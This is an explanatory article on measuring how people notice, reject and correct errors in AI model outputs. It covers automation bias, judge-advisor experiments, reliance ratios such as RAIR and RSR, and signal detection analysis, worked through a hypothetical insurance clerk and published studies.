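# Measuring how people detect and recover from errors when working with fallible AI models

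## What it means to catch and repair a model's error

AI models such as chatbots, coding assistants and diagnostic aids are sometimes wrong. How much harm an error does depends partly on the person who reads it. She may notice and correct it, pass it on without noticing, or notice it and replace it with an error of her own. Research on error detection and recovery tries to measure these outcomes. It draws on human factors (the study of how people operate machines) and the psychology of advice, and it began well before the language models that researchers now apply it to.

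Suppose an analyst asks a language model to summarise a technical report for a client. The summary reads well and is accurate except that it describes a new program as 2.5 times as fast as the old one, when the figure in the report's results table is 2.25. Both figures come from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), in which researchers inserted errors of this sort into manuscripts and tested language models, rather than people, as reviewers.

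### Noticing, locating, correcting, checking

The analyst first has to notice that something is wrong, which may be no more than a feeling that the page is too favourable. She then has to locate the fault, which is the number in the second paragraph, not the sentence about memory use beside it. To correct it, she must take 2.25 from the right row of the table. Finally, she has to check the correction, because the last line of the summary may still give four hours for a ten-hour job, a figure calculated from the incorrect 2.5.

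She can fail at any of these points, and a researcher who looks only at the finished page often can't tell which. Psychologists who study people's own slips deal with this by scoring the stages separately. *Brain Structures and Cognitive Abilities Important for the Self-Monitoring of Speech Errors* counted a speaker who misnamed a picture as having detected the error if she remarked on it or tried another word, whether or not the new word was right. A speaker who replaced one wrong name with another had therefore detected the error but not corrected it.

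People do not always detect an error before they correct it. In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, students thought aloud while working through flawed solutions. Some found the flaw on a first, line-by-line reading. When that failed, students of high ability usually wrote their own solution and compared it with the printed one. One of them skipped the printed solution, solved the problem, then compared the two and finished in 75 seconds. Students of average ability mostly reread the text, and the incorrect solution easily distracted them. The stronger students' method of correcting first works only for someone who could have done the task unaided.

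Rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one only when there are two possible answers. With five options, or a page of prose, the person still has to find or write the right answer. An analyst who distrusts a summary and deletes it has kept a false figure from the client but has no summary to send. Two measures distinguish catching an error from repairing it. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person flags or rejects. The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs after which the person's final answer is right. If rejecting an output includes quietly replacing it, the correction rate cannot exceed the detection rate.

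### Four outcomes, and what accuracy hides

If one treats each output as simply right or wrong, and each response as acceptance or rejection, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| **Output wrong** | Missed error | Detected error |

Researchers usually call a missed error overreliance and a false alarm underreliance, though a stricter definition compares the person with an ideal decision-maker. Both kinds of mistake matter, because someone who rejects every output detects every error but is no use as a checker. Some researchers therefore use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity (how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones) from criterion (how ready the person is to accept any output).

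To fill in the lower row, a researcher must know which outputs are wrong. A planted error is one that researchers deliberately put into a model's output. A selected error is one that the model makes itself, on an item that researchers chose because the model fails on it. A natural error arises in ordinary use, and somebody identifies it afterwards.

Many studies also report a single number, the accuracy of people's final decisions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that measure in 16 of them. The trouble with it is arithmetical. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are right, $h$ the share of those after which the person also ends up right, and $c$ the correction rate. Accuracy is then

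$$A = p\,h + (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 items. In one month, staff finish with the right answer on 81 of those 90 and on 7 of the other 10, for a total of 88. Later they question the model less, and finish with the right answer on 85 of the 90 and 3 of the 10. The total is still 88, but the correction rate has fallen from 70 per cent to 30. Total accuracy is an even weaker measure of error correction when the model is better. If the model errs on one item in a hundred, staff who stop correcting errors altogether lose at most one percentage point of accuracy.

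The model's accuracy is an even poorer guide. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI support for medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) warns against inferring from a model's accuracy that it benefits clinicians, and asks researchers to measure clinicians directly, with and without the aid. The unassisted baseline is performance on the same items without the model's output. If a study lacks this baseline, it is hard to tell whether a person missed an error because of the model or would have been wrong anyway.

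### The flight simulator

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with such a baseline, so the arithmetic can be applied to its data. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and they pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right.

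Students responded correctly to 88.67 events on average with the aid and 83.68 without it. On the six events that the aid failed to announce, the unaided students missed 0.18 on average and the aided students 2.44, which means the unaided students caught 97 per cent of these events and the aided students 59 per cent. (Skitka's discussion gives 65 per cent, but 59 fits the other averages, because 83.03 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events, 3.56 on the unannounced ones and 2.08 on those with wrong instructions add up to 88.67.) The aid led to about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events and, by subtraction, about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. If it had failed on about 20 events instead of 12, with the same mix of failures and the same behaviour, the two groups would have tied.

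Whether that is a good trade depends on which events are missed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) also compared a simulated flight task with and without a computer monitoring aid, and reported that people did better without it. The choice of events may also explain that result.

Skitka's two kinds of failure have become standard categories. An omission error happens when a person overlooks a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. In the experiment, students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. For omission errors, any button press, even the wrong one, counted as awareness of the event, so the 59 per cent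 is a detection rate rather than a correction rate.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of automation bias, distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, the user never consults easily available evidence that contradicts the system. In the strong form, the user knows of the evidence but follows the system anyway. Counting wrong button presses does not separate the two forms, even though the failures occur at different stages. A clearer display of the gauges would presumably help only with the weak form.

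A follow-up experiment with 144 students gave another reason to treat omission and commission errors separately. Students who were taught about the two errors beforehand averaged 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training, but the teaching did not reduce omission errors. Adding a second crew member or putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no measurable difference to either type of error.

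### Why monitoring is hard

Concern about this kind of work began in industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that engineers automate what they can and leave the operator the remaining tasks, which are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Her argument covers the same stages as the analyst's summary. Faults become harder to notice because, as studies of watchkeeping had shown, even a motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. They become harder to diagnose because an operator who no longer runs the process loses working knowledge of it. Taking over becomes harder because manual skill fades without practice. After taking over, the operator also has difficulty telling whether a strange reading means that the fault persists or that they misjudged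 their own control action.

Bainbridge argued that when a computer is given a job because it makes better decisions than people, judging those decisions is "an impossible task" for a person who could not have made them as well. She also noted that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

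Her paper is an argument with examples, mostly from process plants, and not all of it applies to work with AI models. Reading a summary is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply much to the analyst. The point about lost skill and knowledge applies more readily.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey brought together two mostly separate bodies of research, one on automation bias and one on complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of an automated system. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. This happened in Skitka's simulator, where the joystick task needed constant attention, and it can happen in an office where checking a summary competes with other work. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove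 it.

Later writers use the term automation bias more loosely. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. That definition also includes people who had nothing to check the recommendation against, even though their situation is different.

### Advice, trust and reliance

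Another experimental design, the judge-advisor experiment, comes from psychological research on advice. A person (the judge) receives a recommendation from an advisor and decides what to do with it. In the two-step version, the judge answers the question before receiving the recommendation and may revise the answer afterwards. AI researchers use a model as the advisor, and in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answer both before and after the advice. The first answer shows what the person thought beforehand, so that researchers do not mistake agreement with the model for reliance on it. Ratios such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance require both answers. The two-step version is somewhat unrealistic, because few people write down their own answer before they consult a chatbot.

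All these designs record whether the person used the output, a behaviour called reliance. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system because one expects it to do well, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. The two often go together, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, and Raees and Papangelis add that someone may have to use a system they distrust.

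In the flight simulator, students estimated that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Although they underestimated the aid, they still followed two out of three of its wrong instructions. Students who believed that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds (correlations of −0.35 and −0.44), but nobody could have worked out the error rate from the questionnaire.

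### What changes with generative models

Most of this work assumes an aid that gives one discrete recommendation. Language models produce paragraphs, usually over several exchanges, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the older measures break down as a result. A user may accept a model's reasoning but reject its conclusion, or the reverse. She may also keep the structure of a draft and replace half the facts. The four-outcome table can't classify her reliance until the researcher decides whether one output means the whole text, a sentence or a single claim. The analyst's summary is wrong as a document, but nearly every claim in it is right, so rejecting all of it would discard correct claims along with the errors. Questions of taste and personal decisions may have no agreed right answer.

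Fluency makes errors harder to notice, because a language model's false statements are worded as confidently as the true ones around them. The evidence against a false statement may also be elsewhere in the document. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* includes among its inserted errors a result described as significant with a p-value of 0.08, which a reader with some statistics can catch from the sentence alone because the usual threshold is 0.05. Catching the altered speed-up requires comparing it with the results. A few errors can be caught only by looking at the image of a figure, because nothing in the text contradicts them.

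Ibrahim and colleagues suggest finer measures for such outputs, including the acceptance of individual components and edit distance, which is how much the user changed between the draft and the finished text. Edit distance is easy to compute, but it can mislead as a measure of catching errors because changing 2.5 to 2.25 takes one keystroke, the same as adding a comma. To know whether the analyst repaired the summary, a researcher needs a list of its original errors.

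## Counting accepted and rejected advice

In the simplest case, the person and the model both answer yes or no. Suppose an insurance clerk judges whether each of 200 claims is genuine. She records her own answer, sees the model's, and then gives a final answer. The researcher knows which claims are genuine.

| First answers | Claims | What the clerk does after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk and model both right | 110 | Keeps her answer |
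| Only the model right | 40 | Switches in 24, stays wrong in 16 |
| Only the clerk right | 30 | Holds firm in 18, gives way in 12 |
| Clerk and model both wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer |

The clerk alone is right on 140 claims (70 per cent) and the model alone on 150 (75 per cent). Her final answers are right on 152 (76 per cent), so the pair does slightly better than either alone, which is called complementarity. The most common measures apply to these decisions as follows.

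| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the model's ÷ all decisions | 166/200 = 83% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the model's answer ÷ all initial disagreements | 36/70 = 51% |
| Detection rate | Wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs | 18/50 = 36% |
| Correction rate | Right final answers after wrong outputs ÷ all wrong outputs | 18/50 = 36% |
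| False-alarm rate | Right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | 16/150 = 11% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the model right | 24/40 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the model wrong | 18/30 = 60% |
| Final accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all decisions | 152/200 = 76% |

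The results range from 11 to 83 per cent for one person and one set of claims. If she had copied the model every time, her final accuracy would have been 75 per cent, only one point lower, with a RAIR of 100 and an RSR of 0. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticises research on AI-assisted decisions for often treating reliance and decision quality as the same thing.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

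The agreement fraction is easy to collect because it needs only the person's final answer and the model's. But the clerk and the model already agreed on 130 claims before she saw any advice, so 65 of the 83 percentage points are not due to the advice. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, raise this objection to a family of measures. In four medical studies with 330 clinicians, they found agreement with the AI as high as 81 per cent, while its influence on the quality of decisions varied considerably. They propose an index that takes the model's agreement with people's final answers and subtracts its agreement with their first answers. In raw percentages, the clerk's result would be 18 points.

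The switch fraction leaves out the claims on which the clerk and the model agreed from the start, but it does not distinguish her 24 helpful switches from her 12 harmful ones. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports agreement of 66.5 per cent and a switch fraction of 45.3 per cent for 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the model had confirmed, roughly four in ten answers must have matched the model's before people saw its advice.

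For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which Campagner and colleagues trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first answer}|}$$

If the clerk first estimates a repair at £400, the model's estimate is £600 and her final estimate is £550, the weight is 150/200, or 0.75. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means she adopted it. Because the formula uses absolute values, a clerk who responded to the same advice by lowering her estimate to £250 would also score 0.75. The weight also doesn't depend on whether the advice was right.

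With yes/no answers it adds nothing. If yes is 1 and no is 0, every disagreement scores either 0 or 1, and the average is just the switch fraction. (Anyone who takes the formula from the appendix of Raees and Papangelis should know that it is upside down there. The clerk's 0.75 would become 1.33, and a person who ignored the advice would cause a division by zero.)

### RAIR and RSR

None of these three measures separates right outputs from wrong ones, and pooling the two can mislead. When most outputs are right, anything that makes people more willing to accept them will raise a pooled score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations help people use AI advice. With explanations, appropriate reliance scored over all trials rose by 2.1 percentage points for one format of advice and by 3.8 for another. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without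 explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. The experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

The detection, correction and false-alarm rates distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is not enough, because a person can agree with the model without relying on it. When the advice is wrong, the difference also matters ethically, because a doctor who gave up a correct diagnosis because of the model's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed the disease anyway.

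Their solution is to record the person's first answer and keep only the cases in which either the person or the model was right, but not both:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{person first wrong, model right, final answer right}}{\text{person first wrong, model right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{person first right, model wrong, final answer right}}{\text{person first right, model wrong}}$$

Later experiments, such as *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), use the same definitions. Ideally both ratios would equal 1, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will reach this in practice, because some of a model's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

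They reserve the term appropriate reliance for any pair of values that produces complementarity. The clerk barely meets that standard. She beats the model because she kept more right answers against wrong advice (18) than wrong answers against right advice (16). She also gave up 12 right answers, so "appropriate" overstates how well she did. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, dispute the usual definition and use a rational decision-maker as the benchmark.

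Schemmer and colleagues tried out the two ratios on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the model's prediction. The others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

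The difference in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the difference in RSR was far from significant. The paper concludes that highlighting reduced underreliance, and that people were not simply following the model more often, because RSR would then have dropped significantly. The second conclusion is shaky because, judging by the reported test statistic, the data are also compatible with a fall in RSR of about ten points.

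People in the verdict-only group switched answers about equally often whether the model was right or wrong. Their RSR of 72 per cent means that they gave up a right answer in 28 per cent of cases, and their RAIR of 30 per cent means that they gave up a wrong answer in 30 per cent. The paper also interprets the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates look more like a general reluctance to switch. Signal detection theory provides a way to separate the two.

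A study that reports only RAIR or only RSR can mislead, because a general shift towards or away from the model moves the two ratios in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed the features behind a prediction, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

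von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, found a larger contrast. Forty-six people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using one model trained on equal numbers of each disease and another trained mostly on dengue cases. Average RAIR was 0.12 with the dengue-heavy model and 0.55 with the balanced one, while RSR was 0.75 and 0.58. Going by RAIR, people used the balanced model far better, but going by RSR they used it worse.

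### Why RSR and the correction rate differ

The clerk's RSR is 60 per cent and her correction rate is 36 per cent, although both count the same 18 claims. RSR is the share of the 30 wrong outputs on which she was right at first, while the correction rate is the share of all 50 wrong outputs, including the 20 on which she had made the same mistake as the model.

Let $b$ be the share of wrong outputs on which the person's first answer was right, and $r$ the share of the remaining wrong outputs on which she still ends up right. The correction rate is then

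$$c = b \times \text{RSR} + (1-b) \times r$$

For the clerk, $b$ is 30/50 and $r$ is zero, so the correction rate is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This rate depends on how much she knows as well as on how firmly she keeps to it. A clerk with the same RSR who knew the answer to 90 per cent of these claims would correct 54 per cent of the errors, and one who knew 20 per cent would correct 12 per cent. An insurer needs the correction rate to know how many bad decisions get through, but it needs $b$ and RSR separately to decide whether to train staff in assessing claims or in keeping to their own answers against the model's advice.

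Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the model start with the same answer. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the model or on herself. If she changes it, they regard that as collaboration rather than reliance. The exclusion makes sense for a measure of reliance, but it leaves out some errors. Of the clerk's 48 final wrong answers, 20 are not counted in either ratio. These may be the hardest errors to catch, since she has no reason to look again when the model's answer matches her own.

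Papers can also report very different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour, depending on the denominator and on what they count as overreliance. The clerk gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 12 of the 30 cases where this could happen, an overreliance rate of 40 per cent (100 minus RSR). In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis divide by all initial disagreements, of which the clerk had 70, and this gives 17 per cent. If overreliance means ending with any wrong output, including those that matched her first answer, the rate is 32 out of 50, or 64 per cent.

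RSR is also calculated from few cases, only 30 of the clerk's 200 decisions. If these decisions are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 78 per cent. Campagner and colleagues likewise criticise the switch fraction and RAIR for using only part of the data.

The problem is worse for individual participants. He and colleagues gave people batches of six questions, two of which came with wrong outputs, so one person's RSR for a batch could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A participant whose first answers to both of those questions were wrong had no RSR, because the formula then divides zero by zero. In the first batch, the standard deviation of RSR was between 0.43 and 0.47 in the three groups they compared, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1.

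Experimenters can get more cases by showing participants more of the model's errors. The hotel-review model was 86 per cent accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them. This makes RSR easier to measure, but participants see a model that seems much less reliable than it is.

### Asking for a first answer or showing the advice at once

The alternative to the two-step design shows the advice together with the question. Researchers can then calculate agreement, detection, correction, false alarms and final accuracy, but not the switch fraction, RAIR or RSR, because they cannot see whether anyone changed their mind. Four of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this design, and some of them also use the two-step design.

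An unassisted control group can supply part of the missing information. Suppose clerks without the model are right on 60 per cent of the 50 claims that the model gets wrong, and clerks who see its advice at once are right on 36 per cent. The advice has then lowered accuracy on these claims by 24 percentage points, which corresponds to the 12 right answers that the clerk in the example gave up. But the comparison gives only the net effect, so it cannot distinguish 12 losses and no gains from 15 losses and three gains.

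Most researchers measure reliance on wrong advice by asking people for a first answer, but asking for one may itself reduce that reliance. He and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways to make people think before they accept advice. One was to have people decide first and update their decision afterwards. The methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did.

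People who have already worked through a problem can compare the advice with their own answer, and they may be reluctant to change that answer. An RSR from this design therefore probably overstates how well people resist wrong advice when they see it before answering. For the same reason, RAIR may understate how readily they follow correct advice.

First answers can also stop being independent of the model. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, each participant diagnosed 60 patients with each model. With the dengue-heavy model, people chose dengue more and more often in their first answers, before they had seen the advice for that patient. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so it needs confirmation. If it holds up, some of the model's influence is already in the first answer by the later trials and looks like initial agreement, which RAIR and RSR leave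 out. Researchers could avoid this by using a separate unassisted group, or by having people answer a set of questions before they see any of the model's advice.

### What 22 experiments counted

Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and kept 22 peer-reviewed papers that used behavioural measures of appropriate reliance. They sort them into three views of what the term means:

- The traditional view, in 10 studies, looks only at whether the person ends up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.
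- The appropriateness view, also in 10, uses the first answer and the two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues.
- The dominance view, in two, asks whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful, and has a name for each of the eight combinations of right and wrong in the first answer, the advice and the final answer.

The clerk's 20 shared mistakes are overreliance in the traditional view, do not count in the appropriateness view, and are "detrimental reliance" in the dominance view.

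Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, thirteen report overreliance and only eight report underreliance, so researchers have paid less attention to good advice that people reject. Researchers in the wider field probably count accepted and rejected advice less carefully than those in the review, which excluded papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online, on tasks such as classifying birds, approving loans and solving logic puzzles. This limits how far their results apply to professionals. Even if an experienced claims assessor kept her initial answer as often as a crowd worker did, she would start with more right answers and so correct more errors. Seven studies used a simulated AI, which let the researchers control what it answered and when it was wrong, but people may find invented errors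 easier or harder to spot than those of a real system.

### Why trust questionnaires do not replace the counts

Twenty of the 22 studies also asked participants to rate qualities such as trust, confidence or usefulness. These ratings are easy to collect and have some connection with behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's answers on a scale of trust and reliance with what they did. Those who said they relied on the system more also followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, which accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation between people. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less.

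A better questionnaire would not solve the problem, even if it perfectly predicted how often each person accepts advice. It would still predict something like the agreement fraction, which mixes right outputs with wrong ones. A clerk who trusts the model completely and accepts everything will accept all of its right outputs and correct none of its errors, and her trust score does not distinguish between these two results.

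Trust ratings can also stay nearly the same when behaviour changes. In the hotel-review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, but RAIR differed by nine percentage points.

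## Separating the tendency to accept from the ability to discriminate

Suppose the insurer puts a banner on the clerk's screen to warn her that the model makes mistakes. On the same 200 claims, she now rejects 26 of the model's 50 wrong outputs, up from 18, but she also rejects 30 of the 150 right outputs, up from 16. She has become more suspicious of all outputs, right or wrong, and her final accuracy drops from 76 per cent to 73. If the insurer looked only at her detection rate, which rose from 36 per cent to 52, it could easily conclude that the banner had helped her to recognise errors.

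Signal detection theory measures people's tendency to suspect errors separately from their ability to recognise them. It is a standard way to analyse tasks in which someone must pick out a signal, such as a malfunction or a tumour, from a background that resembles it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, with inaccurate and unfair outputs as the signal.

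### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each output looks more or less suspicious to the clerk, on a single scale. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some right outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. In the simplest version, the levels of suspicion for right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of the same width. The clerk has a cutoff on the scale and rejects any output above it.

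A hit, in this section, is the rejection of a wrong output, so the hit rate is the same as the detection rate. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the point halfway between the centres. Nobody can observe either directly, but a researcher can calculate both from the two rejection rates:

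$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\,]$$

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84 per cent lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

Before the banner, the clerk's hit rate was 36 per cent (z = −0.36) and her false-alarm rate was 10.7 per cent (z = −1.24). Her d' was therefore about 0.89 and her c about 0.80. A d' of zero would mean that she rejected right and wrong outputs equally often. The positive c means that she leaned towards acceptance and rejected only outputs that looked quite bad. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion (c = 0), she would have rejected 67 per cent of wrong outputs and 33 per cent of right ones.

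| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d' | c | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any advice | 30 of 50 | 40 of 150 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 70% |
| After the advice | 18 of 50 | 16 of 150 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 76% |
| After the advice, with the banner | 26 of 50 | 30 of 150 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 73% |
| After the advice, with a targeted warning | 26 of 50 | 16 of 150 | 1.29 | 0.60 | 80% |

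In the top row, her first answer counts as a rejection whenever it differs from the model's. Her sensitivity was almost the same before and after the advice. The advice had only moved her cutoff, which raised her accuracy by six percentage points because the model was right on 40 of the 70 claims where they disagreed. The banner moved the cutoff part of the way back. The bottom row is for a different kind of warning, perhaps one that appears only on the types of claim the model handles badly. This warning produces the same detection rate as the banner, so a study would need to report more than detection to distinguish them.

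Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that people's criterion changed. They showed 290 participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present in each. Some participants had no help, and some saw recommendations that were right 70 per cent of the time, either alone or with extra material. Others had a tool for exploring the evidence but saw no recommendation. A hit here means finding a theme that is present, so the figures describe how people judged the puzzle, not the AI.

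In the three groups with recommendations, c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without help. The tool alone made no significant difference to c. The groups did not differ significantly in d' or accuracy, so comparing accuracy would have missed that recommendations made people more inclined to say a theme was present. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible, because knowledge of the task predicted d' but not c. That conclusion seems too strong for a sample of lay participants who each judged ten puzzles in the test phase.

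### Calculating and comparing the two numbers

If someone rejects every wrong output, the hit rate is 1 and its z-score is infinite, so researchers adjust extreme rates before calculating d'. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common rule that replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. Under this rule, a participant who rejects two out of two wrong outputs gets an adjusted hit rate of 0.75, while one who rejects 50 out of 50 gets 0.99. If their false-alarm rates are the same, their d' values differ by about 1.65 purely because of the number of trials.

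The adjustment can also affect conclusions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked language models, acting as overseers, to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors. The overseers caught at least 99 per cent of the errors, however detailed the accompanying account of the checking was. But as the account grew longer, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58 per cent of correct recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a shift in criterion. If that model caught every error throughout, however, the rule above gives it a d' of about 2.2 with no account and 0.6 with the long one, a drop in measured sensitivity. When a model catches nearly every error, the data cannot show whether its sensitivity stayed the same, because the adjusted hit rate depends partly on the rule.

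The formulas also depend on the assumption of equal bell curves, which one hit rate and one false-alarm rate cannot test.

Values of c are harder to compare across papers than values of d', because the sign of c depends on which response counts as a hit. Chen and colleagues use the same coding as this section. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), which also models advice-taking with signal detection theory, counts accepting right advice as a hit, so a positive c means a tendency to reject. Under that coding the clerk's c changes from 0.80 to −0.80, but her d' stays the same.

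Berger and colleagues also use only the cases in which the person and the model initially disagree. The clerk had 70 such cases, in which she originally rejected 18 of 30 wrong outputs and 16 of 40 right ones. That gives a d' of 0.51 and a c of zero, meaning that she was as ready to reject as to accept when she and the model disagreed. Her leaning towards acceptance came entirely from the 130 claims on which she already agreed with the model.

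Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) also use only disagreements, so they are enough to calculate both numbers. With rejection coded as the hit:

$$d' = z(\text{RAIR}) + z(\text{RSR}) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(\text{RAIR}) - z(\text{RSR})\,]$$

This separation helps interpret the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. For people who saw only the model's verdict, the group averages imply a d' of 0.04 and a c of −0.56, so their high RSR came from a reluctance to switch rather than from recognising wrong advice. With highlighting, the averages imply a d' of 0.23 and a c of −0.40, so people may have become slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, as well as more willing to accept it. These estimates are rough because the ratios are averages over people who each saw few cases.

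In the diagnosis experiment by von Felten and colleagues, RAIR and RSR favoured different models. The same calculation gives a d' of 0.33 with the balanced model and −0.50 with the dengue-heavy one. With the dengue-heavy model, people followed wrong advice more often (25 per cent) than right advice (12 per cent). They kept more of their correct answers than with the balanced model only because they rarely switched.

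### Where the cutoff should be

A neutral criterion is not always the best one. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best cutoff. Applied to the rejection of model outputs, it is

$$\beta^{*} = \frac{\text{share of outputs that are right}}{\text{share that are wrong}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}$$

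Here β is a likelihood ratio. When β = 3, the appearance of an output at the cutoff is three times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right. The logarithm of β equals c times d', so the best c is the logarithm of β* divided by d'.

For the clerk, 150 outputs are right and 50 are wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β* is 3 and the best c is about 1.24. Without the banner, her c was 0.80, so she was too ready to reject, even though she let through 64 per cent of the errors. At the best c, she would let through about 79 per cent of them. This would raise her accuracy only from 76 to 76.9 per cent, so most of the possible improvement has to come from better discrimination.

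The result depends heavily on how bad a missed error is relative to a false alarm, and on how often the model errs. If a missed error is three times as bad, β* is 1, and she should reject about two-thirds of wrong outputs and a third of right ones. If the two are equally bad but the model errs only once in a hundred claims, β* is 99 and the best c is above 5, so in practice she should accept everything. With her sensitivity, she adds nothing to the accuracy of such a model. She is useful only if a missed error is far worse than a false alarm, or if she becomes much better at recognising errors.

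Organisations can reasonably want different things from the same checker. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish error detection from synergy, a more demanding goal in which people also trust the system when it works well, and person and system together may eventually outperform the system alone. An insurer that wants only to catch errors may like the banner, but one that wants the best decisions overall should remove it.

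### Comparing the clerk with an ideal decision-maker

Sensitivity measures how well the clerk discriminates, but not how well anyone could have done with the same information. If nothing about a claim reveals whether it is wrong, a low d' is not her fault. Guo and colleagues address this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same evidence.

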